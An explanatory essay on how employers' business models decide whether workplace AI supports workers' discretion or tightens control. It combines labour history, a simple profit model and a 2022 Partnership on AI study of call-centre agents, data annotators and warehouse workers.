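# Business models and AI-augmented jobs: when workers keep autonomy and a say in how AI is used

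## What business models have to do with AI at work

Employers use artificial intelligence both to help workers do their jobs and to manage them, and often one product does both. Customer-service agents in India describe one such product in *Major Themes and Findings*, part of a 2022 study by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on the social effects of AI. The software monitors calls for keywords and tone of voice and shows the agent prompts, such as a likely cause of the customer's problem, a solution to offer, or a warning to slow down. Some employers let agents ignore prompts they thought were wrong, while others required agents to follow them in all but extreme cases. Where an employer also used the software's assessments in performance reviews, ignoring a prompt could lower the agent's score.

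The software does not determine which arrangement an employer chooses. One explanation for the difference is that companies competing on skilled service want something different from their software than companies competing on cheap labour.

A firm's business model here means how it earns money and organises work to do so, including its pay, staffing, turnover and use of outside contractors. Autonomy, or discretion, is a worker's freedom to decide how, when and in what order to do the work. In practice it depends on decision rights, meaning who makes the final decision on a particular choice, such as whether to follow an AI suggestion. Worker input is workers' individual or collective influence on which AI systems an employer introduces, how developers design them and how managers use them.

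Augmentation is the use of AI to help a worker do a task that the worker remains responsible for. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it more broadly, as the use of any software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates what human managers have traditionally done. The call-centre prompt is augmentation while the agent makes the final decision. Once the agent's score depends on following the prompt, the employer is using it to manage the agent. Bruegel's *The impact of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs*, a review of the evidence, concludes that the effects on job quality tend to be worse where algorithmic tools prescribe what workers do than where they support workers.

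Deskilling means redesigning a job so that it needs less skill, knowledge or judgement than before. It can happen even when workers keep their autonomy. For example, an agent who is free to ignore every prompt from the AI may still spend less of the day working out what is wrong.

### Autonomy and influence

Workers' "control" over AI can mean autonomy in doing the task or influence over which system arrives and on what terms, and people often merge the two. Boxall, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Can different types of employee involvement in decision-making suppress the effects of...*, used a 2021 European survey to study a similar distinction. They measured task discretion by how often employees could choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. They measured influence over the organisation of work by whether managers consult employees before setting their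 objectives, whether employees help to improve work processes, and whether they can influence decisions that are important for their work. Among some 31,000 employees, influence did more than task discretion to reduce the harm that fast work and tight deadlines do to well-being. An earlier British study found the reverse, so it is not settled which helps more, but the two clearly have different effects.

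They also come apart often. Gallie and Zhou (2020), in *Employee involvement, work engagement and skill development*, found that in 2015 about 20% of employees in the EU and Norway had high task discretion and little say over the organisation, while 16% had the reverse. Over a third of employees, in other words, had one without the other. (These figures cover employees' own influence. Worker input also includes whatever unions and other representatives win on their behalf.)

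An agent who is free to ignore the AI's prompt on every call can easily have had no say in choosing the software or deciding what it records. Partnership on AI points out that the people who buy workplace AI are several layers above the people who use it.

Workers can have input into how AI is used without having much autonomy. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) describes a good example at a German-based logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which it calls LogisticsCorp. Workers there wore sensors, and an AI system classified their movements (walking, bending, lifting) so that engineers could look for bottlenecks and wasted steps. The company has a works council, a body elected by employees that has legal rights to be informed, consulted or asked for consent on workplace changes. After trials at four sites, management and the works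 councils signed an agreement that makes participation voluntary, keeps the data anonymous and bans measurements during breaks. It also rules out tracking individuals in real time, which the software could have done. Engineers and local managers then worked out changes to the job without involving the workers, some of whom called themselves "lab rats". Workers had real influence over the terms of the system through their representatives, but very little over what the company did with the results.

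### From Taylor to the high road

Employers faced the choice between using workers' judgement and replacing it long before computers. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) argued for replacing it. He wanted managers to gather the knowledge that tradesmen carry in their heads, reduce it to rules and formulae, and plan each worker's task at least a day ahead, including the method and the exact time allowed. His best-known example is a gang at Bethlehem Steel who loaded about 12½ tons of pig iron per man per day. Taylor chose one labourer, had a supervisor tell him when to lift and when to rest, and got 47½ tons. The man's pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. This counts against any theory in which good pay and discretion always go together, because he earned much more under very tight control.

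But the premium was fragile. Employers cut such incentives as soon as the labour market let them, according to the Marxist writer Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman saw in Taylor's system a general principle, the separation of conception from execution, in which planners decide how to do the work and workers carry it out. He thought the machine shop showed this better than the pig-iron work. A machinist at a lathe had to balance a dozen variables, from the hardness of the metal to the shape of the cutting tool. Taylor experimented with these variables for 26 years and built the results into a special slide rule. His machinists then had to follow instructions derived from the data instead of their own experience. Call-centre agents who must obey a prompt are in a similar position. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025)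 notes that Braverman thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily strips every job of skill, although readers often credit him with that view.

The economist Andrew Friedman argued in 1977 that managers can also keep their authority by giving workers some discretion. *Responsible autonomy* (Abgeller, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) summarises his distinction between direct control, which means close supervision and monitoring, and responsible autonomy. Under responsible autonomy, managers let workers decide how to organise, time and pace their tasks, and rely on them to identify with the firm's competitive aims. Friedman thought that central, skilled workers were more likely to get responsible autonomy and peripheral workers direct control. He also thought employers conceded discretion because workers could resist, labour was scarce or demand for the product was high. Even then,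 the employer stays in charge overall, because managers still set the purpose of the work and workers decide only the details. Friedman expected a broad move towards responsible autonomy, but it did not happen.

Later writers on job quality distinguish between high-road firms, which compete by employing skilled, better-paid staff who use judgement, and low-road firms, which rely on low pay, tight control and easily replaced staff. Osterman's *In Search of the High Road* reviews the debate over this distinction, which scholars and campaigners often use as a framework for improving work. The distinction is useful shorthand, but it combines pay, skill and discretion, so Taylor's labourer, who was well paid but minutely supervised, fits neither category.

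### The claim and its rivals

Applied to AI, the argument is that a company has largely settled what it pays, how long it trains people, how soon it expects them to leave and how far it trusts their judgement before it looks at any software, and that those choices determine which AI tools look useful. If experienced staff make money for the firm by using their judgement, a tool that gives them better information is worth buying. A firm that trains people in days and expects to replace them in months relies less on their judgement, so it has more use for software that gives workers instructions and checks that they followed them. Partnership on AI makes this claim directly, and adds that these early choices probably affect workers more than anything their immediate managers decide. However, its findings come from workers, whose accounts are better evidence of how employers used the software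 than of why they bought it.

The technology itself might explain as much as the business model does. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, propose that AI typically reduces autonomy at first, because companies pool their data and move decisions upwards. Later, some companies may use AI to push decisions back down, while others stay centralised. They have not tested this theory, and they accept that strategy and competition influence which path a company takes, so the business model could still matter. Cause and effect are also unclear. Partnership on AI suggests that developers may have built tools for control because early AI could handle only narrow tasks, or because managers who already believed in control created demand for them. It does not choose between these explanations.

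Another explanation is worker power and law. German employers need the works council's approval to introduce technical systems that can monitor performance, and Krzywdzinski and colleagues give this framework much of the credit for LogisticsCorp's decision to study processes rather than individual workers. Across Europe, Gallie and Zhou found that union membership and tight labour markets partly accounted for country differences in how many employees had both discretion and a say, after allowing for occupation, industry and computer use. General education and the spread of advanced technology also accounted for some of the differences.

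Finally, pressure from the product market may leave employers little choice. Braverman's account of the Ford Motor Company is the best historical example, and it is a difficult one for the business-model claim. Demand for the Model T was so strong that Ford reorganised production around a moving assembly line, which by early 1914 had cut assembly time by nine-tenths. Workers hated it. Turnover reached 380% in 1913, and late that year the company had to hire 963 people for every 100 it wanted to add. Ford then announced the five-dollar day, which kept people in the job and allowed managers to drive them harder. Here the production system came first, and turnover and pay followed from it. Because Ford could undercut its competitors, they had to adopt the line too, and workers gradually ran out of other places to go. An outsourcer today, which employs staff to do contract work for client companies,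 might be in a similar position to those competitors. If the client's contract fixes the price and length of a call, the outsourcer's managers have little choice of business model.

Telling these explanations apart requires comparing cases that are alike in most other respects. Firms in one country might sell the same service and use the same software, yet give workers very different amounts of discretion. If those differences match differences in pay, training and turnover from before the software arrived, that would be strong evidence for the business model. If a single company treats similar workers differently in two countries, that suggests law or unions are the cause. Technology is the better explanation if autonomy falls by about the same amount wherever firms introduce a given type of system, in high-road and low-road firms alike. And if firms that used to differ become more alike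 when price competition increases, the product market is probably the cause.

LogisticsCorp does not fit a single explanation. The software could have monitored individuals, but the agreement prevented it, which is evidence that law, rather than the technology, shaped how it was used. But legal rights did not get workers into the discussions about improving the job. The researchers interviewed managers at the software's maker and could not identify one customer that used it to empower workers, which suggests that something about the product, or about the companies that buy it, discourages that use. LogisticsCorp also had no workshops in which managers and workers looked for improvements together, so the exclusion may have continued the way the company already ran. One case cannot settle which of these explains the exclusion.

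### Three kinds of work

Call-centre work has the longest history of electronic monitoring among the jobs considered here. Agents handle calls or text chats, either for the company whose customers they serve or for an outsourcer. AI software can suggest solutions, coach agents on their tone, log a caller's details and predict how the customer will rate the call. Some of this is welcome, since automatic logging reduces typing and wrist strain. The contested decisions are what to tell the customer and how long to spend. These matter commercially as well as to the agent, because some companies see a call as a chance to keep a customer and others see it as a cost.

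Warehouse workers receive, store, pick and pack goods, and many had little discretion over how they did it even before AI. Industrial engineers have long set standard times for a job by adding up predetermined times for basic movements such as grasping and releasing. Software can now record when each worker starts and finishes a task and the time between tasks. At LogisticsCorp, a single sensor produced 3,000 to 4,000 data points per second. In some warehouses, robots bring items to workers who used to walk 10 or 20 miles a day to fetch them. Questions about autonomy in warehouses mostly concern pace, breaks and what happens to workers who fall behind.

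Data annotators label the images, video or text that developers use to train AI models. In video, this once meant tracing an object's outline by hand and then adjusting it through dozens or hundreds of frames. With pre-labelling, a model proposes the labels and a person checks and corrects them. Unlike in the other two jobs, the client is paying for the worker's judgement, such as where the edge of an object lies. But clients also set deliverables and deadlines, so the firm that employs the annotators may control less of the job than a warehouse operator does.

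## When giving workers discretion pays the employer

If business models explain how employers use AI, discretion must be profitable for some employers and unprofitable for others. To help work out which, suppose a company can organise the same job in two ways. Under discretion (D), workers decide how to do the job and earn a higher wage. Under control (C), the company prescribes the work, checks that workers follow the instructions and pays less.

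### A simple model

For one worker over one year, the company's profit under discretion is V_D − w_D − t_D × R − L. Under control it is V_C − w_C − t_C × R − m. Discretion pays when the first figure is larger, which rearranges to:

(V_D − V_C) + (t_C − t_D)R + m > (w_D − w_C) + L

V is the value of what the worker produces. In a call centre it would include customers who stay because an agent solved an unusual problem, so V_D − V_C is large where problems vary and small where a script covers nearly everything. Yearly turnover, t, is the share of jobs that the company has to refill each year, and R is the cost of refilling one, including recruitment, training and the weaker work of a beginner. The monitoring cost that discretion saves is m, which covers supervisors' time as well as software. On the other side, w is the wage and L is the loss from misused discretion, such as careless refunds,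 slow work or honest mistakes that a rule would have prevented. (V_D is the value of output before any misuse, so L does not count the same loss twice.)

The figures in this example are invented, although the turnover and replacement cost are close to industry estimates for American call centres. Giving workers discretion adds $4,000 per worker per year to the value of output. It also cuts turnover from 60% to 30%, which saves $4,500 when replacing a worker costs $15,000, and it saves $2,500 in monitoring. These gains total $11,000. The company pays $7,000 more in wages and loses $3,000 to misuse of discretion, leaving a net gain of $1,000.

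| Illustrative case, per worker-year | Gains from discretion | Costs of discretion | Better for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $11,000 | $10,000 | Discretion, by $1,000 |
| AI cuts m to $500 | $9,000 | $10,000 | Control, by $1,000 |
| AI cuts m to $500 and its advice adds $2,500 to the output gap | $11,500 | $10,000 | Discretion, by $1,500 |
| Original figures, but R is $5,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Control, by $2,000 |

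In the second case, the workers are as skilled and honest as before. But the employer trusted them partly because watching them was expensive, and AI has removed most of that expense.

The third case assumes that AI advice adds more value under discretion than under control. If it helps everyone equally, the output gap does not change. If it mostly helps beginners, V_C may rise faster than V_D, and R may also fall because new staff need less training. Both changes make control more attractive. The evidence could support either outcome. Shirangi and Pittinsky cite telemarketing research by Jia and colleagues (2024) in which AI assistance greatly improved the creativity and performance of highly skilled workers and did little for the others. A tool like that would widen the gap for a company that already employs skilled people.

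The fourth case is closest to the claim about business models, because control is more profitable even before the company adopts AI. Solving the inequality for R gives the replacement cost above which discretion pays. With the original figures, that threshold is about $11,700. Once AI has cut m to $500, it rises to about $18,300. Cheaper monitoring therefore changes the decision only for companies whose replacement costs fall between the two thresholds. A company with a replacement cost of $5,000 was already using control, and one at $25,000 keeps discretion.

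### What the model leaves out

The inequality counts only the employer's gains and costs. The $7,000 wage gap is a cost to the company but income to the worker. In the second case, control leaves the company $1,000 better off and the worker $7,000 worse off, so together they lose $6,000 a year. (The joint loss is smaller if the higher wage only matches what better-qualified people could earn elsewhere.) In principle, both sides could do better than under control by agreeing on a smaller wage gap. If workers accepted a gap of $5,500 in return for keeping their discretion, the company would be $500 better off and they would still earn $5,500 more. An individual call-centre agent can't offer that deal, but a union might. Bargaining power therefore affects whether workers keep their discretion, as well as how the two sides divide the money.

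Law can remove an option. At LogisticsCorp, for example, the works councils' agreement on sensors ruled out real-time tracking of individuals, no matter how much money it might have saved.

The calculation also excludes harm to workers, such as strain or injury, unless it leads them to quit, work less well or sue. Where workers are cheap to replace, they bear most of the harm themselves, so the employers with the strongest financial case for tight control also have the least financial reason to notice its effects on workers.

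### Why pay, hiring and discretion go together

The model also has an internal problem, because the company could give workers discretion and keep paying the lower wage. On the original figures, even if turnover stayed at 60%, it would gain $4,000 in output, save $2,500 on monitoring and lose $3,000 to misuse. That would leave it $3,500 ahead of control, more than the $1,000 it gains from discretion with good pay. If this worked, no profit-seeking employer would pay the premium.

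L is probably not fixed. How people use their freedom depends on who they are and how the employer treats them. *Screening, Competition, and Job Design* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) studied this in an experimental labour market, with a focus on high-performance work systems, which give workers more discretion. In the experiment, discretion made a worker's effort more productive but also created more opportunities to shirk. The paper examined what happened when employers could screen workers for their attitude to work, and when there was competition in the labour market.

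Both conditions causally affected whether high-discretion jobs were viable. This is difficult to establish outside a laboratory, because companies that screen carefully usually differ from others in many other ways. Employers in the experiments also created two kinds of job without being told to. "Bad" jobs combined low discretion with low wages and little rent-sharing, meaning that the employer kept most of the surplus from the work. "Good" jobs gave workers high discretion, high wages and a substantial share of the surplus.

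Bartling and colleagues attribute the profitability of the good jobs to complementarities between discretion, rent-sharing and screening, meaning that each is worth more to an employer who also uses the others. Screening lowers L, because the employer can give freedom to people who will probably use it well. A generous wage gives those people a reason to repay the trust. Without screening or a generous wage, discretion mostly gives workers an opportunity to shirk. In the illustrative example, if an employer that cannot screen loses $5,000 to misuse instead of $3,000 and every other figure stays the same, control is $1,000 more profitable than discretion.

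The role of competition is less obvious. One plausible reason it matters is that workers gain more from a reputation for reliable work when several employers might bid for them, which gives them a reason to earn one.

Complementarity explains why jobs might fall into two clusters instead of spreading out evenly, which the inequality alone does not explain. It also means that a manager who tries the practices one at a time can easily draw the wrong conclusion. A low-paying company that hires quickly and then gives its agents more freedom may well see worse results and decide that its agents cannot handle freedom. To benefit, it would also have to change how it hires and pays, which amounts to changing its business model.

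This laboratory experiment is good support for the idea that pay and hiring practices influence which AI tools an employer finds useful. It shows that the mechanism can produce high-road and low-road jobs without any difference in technology, but not how many real employers choose for this reason. Other combinations of pay and control are also possible. Ford's five-dollar day reduced turnover by raising pay while keeping the assembly line's tight control, so higher pay can have some of the effects attributed to discretion in the model.

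AI may also increase workers' discretion by improving screening. Software that records how well agents solve customers' problems gives an employer better evidence about whom to trust. The employer could use the same records either to give reliable people more freedom or to discipline everyone.

### When control makes people work less

Controlling workers may reduce their effort, on top of what the employer spends on software and supervisors. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, ran an experiment in which one person, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal, at a cost to themselves. The principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. On average, agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum.

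The average fell even though a minimum rules out the lowest choices, so people who would have done more than the minimum must have cut back by more than the others had to add. Falk and Kosfeld attribute this to agents feeling mistrusted.

In the model, this lowers V_C. When AI cut the monitoring saving to $500, control was worth $1,000 more than discretion. If close monitoring also makes each worker produce $1,500 less in a year, discretion is worth $500 more than control. The employer may not notice, because the budget shows the savings on supervision but not the effort that workers have stopped volunteering.

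But the effect depends on how the rule comes about. When Kessler and Leider (2012) let the two sides make informal agreements in *Norms and Contracting*, a minimum that both had agreed to often did not reduce effort. In other experiments, the drop in effort disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. If workers resent having a rule imposed on them, the same monitoring system could reduce effort less when the employer has negotiated its terms with them. That would give even an employer committed to control a commercial reason to consult workers. However, these experiments involve small exchanges between two people. An employee who has worked under call monitoring for years may no longer take it as a personal sign of distrust, or may resent it much more.

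### Information pushes decisions down, communication pulls them up

In the model so far, AI can change two things, monitoring and advice. Research on earlier workplace software suggests a further distinction, between technology that gives people information and technology that helps them communicate. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that economists had been lumping the two together even though they have opposite effects. Easier access to information lets people solve more problems on their own, while easier communication lets them ask someone higher up, or lets someone higher up decide. Their examples are the nurse, who can now diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor, and the ambassador, who could once decide on war and peace and now mostly passes on decisions made by the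 government at home.

They use a theory in which a company's hierarchy exists to economise on knowledge. Workers meet a stream of problems, some common and some rare. They learn to handle the most common ones and pass the rest to a manager. Learning to handle one more kind of problem costs an amount a, while each question to a manager takes up h of the manager's time. If M is the cost of that time and f(z) is how often the hardest problem a worker can handle comes up, the company should keep training workers until:

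a = h × M × f(z)

The employer should teach workers to handle more kinds of problems until the cost of learning one more equals the cost of the questions it would save. If information gets cheaper, it becomes worth teaching workers to handle rarer problems, so they decide more for themselves. If communication gets cheaper, questions cost less and only the most common problems are worth teaching, so workers decide less.

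To test this, Bloom and colleagues combined a 2006 survey of plant managers with a commercial database of companies' software. The sample covered about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They counted workers as autonomous if the workers mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task. Workers mostly controlled the pace in only 11% of cases and the allocation of tasks in 12%. For plant managers, autonomy meant being able to invest, hire, launch products and make sales decisions without asking headquarters.

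The results for information technologies matched the theory's predictions. Plants whose workers had software for computer-aided design and manufacturing gave those workers more autonomy. Plant managers had more autonomy in companies with enterprise resource planning systems, which combine data on orders, stocks, machines and finance. Internal data networks, the communication technology, were associated with less autonomy for plant managers. For production workers the association was also negative, but not statistically significant.

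Rival theories fit this pattern less well. If software mattered mainly because it helped parts of a company coordinate, both kinds should have given plant managers more autonomy. If it mattered mainly because it gave headquarters better information, both should have given them less. If its main effect were automation, design and manufacturing software should have reduced the range of decisions left to workers.

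The causal evidence is better for managers than for workers. SAP, the market leader in enterprise resource planning software, is based in Walldorf, Germany, and companies further away were less likely to adopt such software. Bloom and colleagues used this distance to separate the software's effect from the possibility that decentralised companies buy more of it, and the result held up. They used differences in telecommunications prices similarly for data networks. They had no equivalent for the design and manufacturing software, so the finding about workers remains a correlation. They estimate that a 60% increase in the use of that software would go with only about a 1.6% increase in worker autonomy.

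The data come from factories two decades ago, and current AI products often combine the two technologies. An AI assistant that explains an unfamiliar fault makes information easier for the agent to get. If the same product sends every call to a central team that decides what agents should say about that fault, it also makes communication easier. In theory, these changes push autonomy in opposite directions, so knowing only that a company has "adopted AI" is little help in predicting the result. It would be more useful to know which questions agents can now answer themselves and which decisions have moved to someone else.

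The effect of monitoring on workers' discretion also depends on what is monitored. Bloom and colleagues discuss Prendergast (2002), who showed that better measures of output should lead to more delegation, because an employer can reward good results and leave the method to the worker. Technology that makes it easier to watch inputs should have the opposite effect. For example, Baker and Hubbard studied on-board computers in American trucking, which made it easier to check how carefully truckers drove. With these computers, trucking companies brought more of the driving in-house and delegated less.

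In the model, better measurement of output reduces L, because misused discretion shows up in the results. Better measurement of inputs reduces m. A call centre can more safely leave agents alone if it uses AI to find out whether customers had to ring back about the same problem. Using AI to check whether agents said the recommended phrase makes it cheaper to control how they work. An employer paid for solved problems would have more use for output measurement than one paid for calls handled to a script.

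### Two paths after adoption

The model compares two settled arrangements but doesn't cover how a company gets from one to the other. Shirangi and Pittinsky propose a sequence that partly explains this. In their account, companies first automate routine tasks and leave most decisions where they were. Workers then lose autonomy, after which companies either stay centralised or push decisions back down. A company may also mix these two paths or move back and forth between them.

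On the first path, called sustained centralisation, the AI system improves as it gathers data, so it makes sense to give it more decisions, which produce more data. Managers also have an incentive to do this, because savings from automating a task are easier to measure than new business from using people better. People in most jobs lose autonomy, though those who run the AI may gain it. The framework's example of centralised knowledge is Walmart, which can use a single dataset to predict what customers will buy more accurately than individual store managers can.

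The second path is renewed decentralisation, in which AI supports decisions made lower in the organisation. A store manager might use AI analysis of local data to decide what to stock. Retraining and edge computing (processing data close to where it arises instead of in a central system) make this path more likely. Shirangi and Pittinsky also expect it more often in organisations with a tradition of delegating, or where regulation encourages local use of AI.

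The two paths fit the model fairly well. A central system that keeps improving raises V_C, and retraining raises V_D. The first path may also be hard to leave, because after several years of following instructions, staff may not have learned the judgement that would make discretion profitable, and those who had it may have left. The company would have to pay for retraining and accept mistakes before it saw any return. A temporary loss of autonomy could therefore become permanent even where discretion would eventually have been more profitable.

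The framework is still only a theory, and Shirangi and Pittinsky call for studies that follow companies and their workers for years as they adopt AI. Both paths start from the same deep use of AI, and the framework lists many influences on the choice between them (culture, industry, competition, strategy and human capital) without weighting them, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it. Researchers could make it testable by measuring those influences before a company adopts AI and predicting which path the company will take.

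The most useful evidence that Shirangi and Pittinsky cite comes from outside business. Meijer and colleagues (2021) compared the Berlin and Amsterdam police, who were using largely the same AI technology. It became an "algorithmic cage" in a hierarchical, bureaucratic organisation, where officers had less autonomy and more pressure to follow its recommendations. It became an "algorithmic colleague" that supported officers' decisions where the organisation valued professional judgement. This is evidence that the technology alone does not determine how much autonomy workers keep. But police forces do not compete for customers or choose between high-wage and low-wage ways of making a profit, so an organisation's habits can produce the same split without any of the calculations above.

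## Annotators, warehouse workers and call-centre agents in one 2022 study

Stephanie Bell, a researcher at Partnership on AI, built her account of workplace AI around how companies choose to compete. *AI and Job Quality* (Bell, 2022) sets out Partnership on AI's version of the business-model claim. The research she cites for it links autonomy with job satisfaction and short tenure with dissatisfaction. That research does not compare the software that high-road and low-road companies buy, so support for that part of the claim has to come from her own fieldwork.

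Bell lists company culture, industry trends and the products on the market as causes alongside the business model. She expects the results to vary with legal protection and workers' bargaining power.

### Who took part

From November 2021 to March 2022, 78 workers at three sites kept diaries about the AI they used, answering Bell's questions in text, voice or video. Her team then interviewed 47 of them over Zoom.

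| Site | Diaries | Interviews | Recruited through | Union members among diarists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agents, India | 20 | 11 | Recruitment firm | 0 |
| Data annotators, sub-Saharan Africa | 41 | 28 | Their employer | 0 |
| Warehouse workers, United States | 17 | 8 | Recruitment firm | 4 |

Bell considered recruiting through unions, but few or none existed in the relevant jobs in poorer countries. She also worried that union activists in the United States would know more about workplace technology than their colleagues.

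The annotators all worked for one company, so more than half of the diaries and interviews come from a single employer. The company had built its own annotation tools and wanted to know what its staff thought of them. It chose employees who had used the tools and forwarded Bell's invitation to their personal email addresses. The annotators took part in their own time and on their own devices, and the company agreed in writing to see only general themes. Bell mostly interviewed them in small groups because they were colleagues, but she interviewed anyone with supervisory duties alone so that everyone could speak more freely.

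These precautions are sensible, but they can't correct for which employees the company invited, or for the fact that a company interested in its workers' opinions probably treats them better than most.

The three sites differ in almost every way, and Bell chose them partly for that reason. According to Partnership on AI's *Our Approach*, one aim was to explore whether something inherent in AI changes work in the same way regardless of country, industry or skill. A change that workers report at all three sites is less likely to come from local conditions. However, the differences between the sites make it hard to isolate the effect of the business model, because so much else varies along with it.

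### Call-centre agents in India

Offshore call-centre work in India is a stable, middle-class job. Many agents are graduates, and they often work nights to match office hours in richer English-speaking countries. During calls, agents saw prompts based on keywords and on their own volume, speed and choice of words. Some prompts reminded them to use the scripted greeting or end the call by a certain time. In text chats, software offered a small set of template replies. Software also predicted how satisfied the customer would be.

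Call-centre agents remembered prompts they thought were wrong, whether or not their employers made them comply. Those who were free to ignore a prompt felt more control over the quality of their service.

Both rules produce much the same call when a prompt is right. They differ only when the agent disagrees with the prompt, so the commercial value of letting agents decide depends on how often they disagree and how often they are right to. This is part of the gap in output between the two arrangements in the model of discretion and control. The study's only evidence on this point is the agents' opinion. They were experienced and found the software inconsistent, but nobody checked their decisions against what happened to the customers.

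Employers also used the software's assessments differently. Some used them only for coaching, so agents could weigh the feedback against what had happened on the call and adopt it where it made sense. Others fed the assessments directly into performance evaluations, which lost much of that context. An agent might know that a caller was already furious about a late delivery when the call began, but a manager who looks only at a low predicted satisfaction score would not. Bell thinks the managers probably meant to make evaluation more rigorous but made it more arbitrary.

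Employers decide separately whether agents must follow the prompts and whether the assessments count towards agents' evaluations, and Bell does not report how often the two went together. If the employers that required compliance also scored agents, that would suggest a consistent approach to managing people, as the business-model claim predicts. If the two were unrelated, the choices might depend more on individual managers or the software's default settings.

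Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023), which drew partly on Bell's fieldwork, warns that managers often find it difficult or undesirable to override AI suggestions about pay, promotion and performance. A company can therefore say truthfully that a human makes the final decision, even if managers follow the software's score in most cases.

Bell found that scoring also pushed agents towards standard displays of empathy with customers, because the software recognised those. In Partnership on AI's *What Workers Say About Workplace AI*, an interview from before the study came out, she said that following the real-time script sometimes made customers angrier. If that happened often, requiring agents to comply with the script made service worse, but the study has no customer data to show how often it happened.

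The agents' employers had bought software that assessed the agents' emotional tone, but the agents wanted help with customers' emotions. Many said that angry customers were among the worst parts of the job, and that they never knew whether the next one would be abusive. Several wanted a warning beforehand, or technology that would help to calm the customer down, and they were confident that customers would benefit too.

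### Annotators who tested their own software

The annotators marked objects such as cars and stop signs in driving footage, which developers use to train self-driving systems. Their employer had recently given them two pre-labelling tools. In a still image, the annotator selected the outermost corners of some objects and the software filled in the rest of the outline. In a video, the annotator outlined an object in one frame and the software predicted its outline in later frames, sometimes hundreds of them. The company also had software that approved or rejected finished annotations without an explanation of what needed to improve.

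These annotators also tested the pre-labelling tools and suggested improvements. They had no strict targets for quality or output, while colleagues on ordinary client work had specific deliverables and deadlines. The testers could still earn bonuses for speed and accuracy. These terms matter because someone who loses pay by stopping to investigate a software error has a good reason to fix it quickly without reporting it.

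The arrangement worked fairly well. The testers said their team leaders and the developers were open to suggestions, and the company adopted some of their improvements. The testers also took pride in finding bugs. A strong majority preferred the new tools to working more manually. With the tools, they finished faster and spent less time on tedious frame-by-frame work, and some were less tired at the end of a shift.

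But the tools also changed the job. Some annotators had thought of drawing outlines as a craft or an art, and enjoyed doing it precisely. Now they spent less time creating and more time "fixing" or "cleaning" what the software had produced. When the software failed badly, they had to wait for it to finish a wrong annotation and then hunt for each error, and many would rather have done the whole task by hand. They found this more frustrating because the label "artificial intelligence" had led them to expect the software to be more accurate than they were.

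So the same workers gained a say in the design of their tools and kept unusually loose targets, but lost some of the skilled part of their work. They experienced deskilling without tighter supervision. Many welcomed the easier work while others missed the challenge, so it is hard to call the change simply a loss. An employer that listens to its workers can still leave them with less skilled jobs, especially if the software they help to improve takes over the part that needed skill.

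One annotator's idea shows how narrow the annotators' influence was. Good and bad pre-labels arrived mixed together, so annotators kept switching between quick approvals and slow repairs without knowing which would come next. The annotator thought people should be able to set the failed images aside and repair them together after finishing the good ones. This would probably have been more efficient and more pleasant. When asked whether they had proposed it to managers or developers, the annotator replied that their job was to improve the tool's effectiveness, not to offer ideas like this.

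Nobody had rejected the idea, and the testers did not describe their managers as hostile. The company had invited comments on the software, and the annotator took this to mean the software only. But they wanted a change to the work itself. They wanted to decide the order of their tasks, a basic form of task discretion. Managers who ask only about a tool's accuracy are unlikely to hear about this sort of problem, however sincerely they ask. The testers could help change the software, unlike the workers at LogisticsCorp, but they had no comparable negotiated rights over its use.

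This is one anecdote, and other annotators may have raised wider ideas without telling Bell. She also notes that not everyone in the study wanted to be consulted. Still, the testers had the most input of the workers in her study, and their employer had set aside time for it, so it is striking that such a simple idea came up only in an interview with an outsider.

In its 2023 guidelines, Partnership on AI says workers should take part from the start, know enough about the technology to contribute, and have enough power to steer a project or end it if it would cause unacceptable harm. It warns that without that power, consultation can cover up problems with a "veneer of worker credibility". By that standard, the annotators had too little power. They could improve the pre-labelling software, but there is no sign that they could have refused it.

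### Warehouse workers in the United States

In the American warehouses, a handheld scanner both gave workers instructions and timed them. It showed where to move an item or which truck to load, and confirmed whether the worker had found the right item and put it in the right place. It also recorded how many tasks the worker completed each hour and the time between them. Other software set targets for the site based on past performance and the company's goals, warned workers who fell behind and notified managers if they stayed behind for too long.

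Many of the workers liked the error checks. They took pride in accurate work, and the scanners made it harder to use the wrong label or leave something in the wrong location. Employers can provide this help without threatening workers with dismissal. But the scan that confirms the item also records the time, so an employer that buys the device for accuracy already has most of what it needs to control the pace of work.

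One woman, whose account Bell considers representative, described what happens when a company uses both. The software tracked her from the moment she clocked in, including trips to get water or use the bathroom, and showed whether she was on pace. Her employer commonly fired people who fell behind, even if they had an understandable reason such as a health condition that required more breaks. Falling behind made her anxious until she had caught up. She and some of the others admitted to skipping safe lifting techniques to save time, because being slow seemed a more immediate danger than getting hurt. (Injury records are better evidence of how often that ends badly than 17 diaries.)

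Workers who had started before the robots arrived, or who had moved from less automated warehouses, said automation also reduced the variety of their tasks. Some of the buildings covered as much ground as seven New York City blocks, but a worker might now spend the whole shift at a workstation no larger than 10 feet by 10 feet, doing a few tasks as robots delivered items. Several said they felt like robots. Some workers were glad to walk less, while others missed the exercise or worried about repeating the same movements.

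The smaller workstation also limited what the warehouse workers could contribute. People who walk around a warehouse see where goods pile up and which routes waste time, so they can suggest more improvements than people who see only one station. A company that reorganises work this way may later ask its staff for ideas, get few useful ones and conclude that consulting them isn't worthwhile. Reducing workers' autonomy can therefore weaken their input even if the company never decided to exclude them.

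### Which comparison is most informative

The annotators had time to think and managers who listened, while the warehouse worker was timed and worked under threat of dismissal. This contrast may not be one between high-road and low-road employers. The jobs are on different continents, in different industries and under different laws, and they involve different technology. The annotators were also testers, on terms that their own colleagues did not have. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

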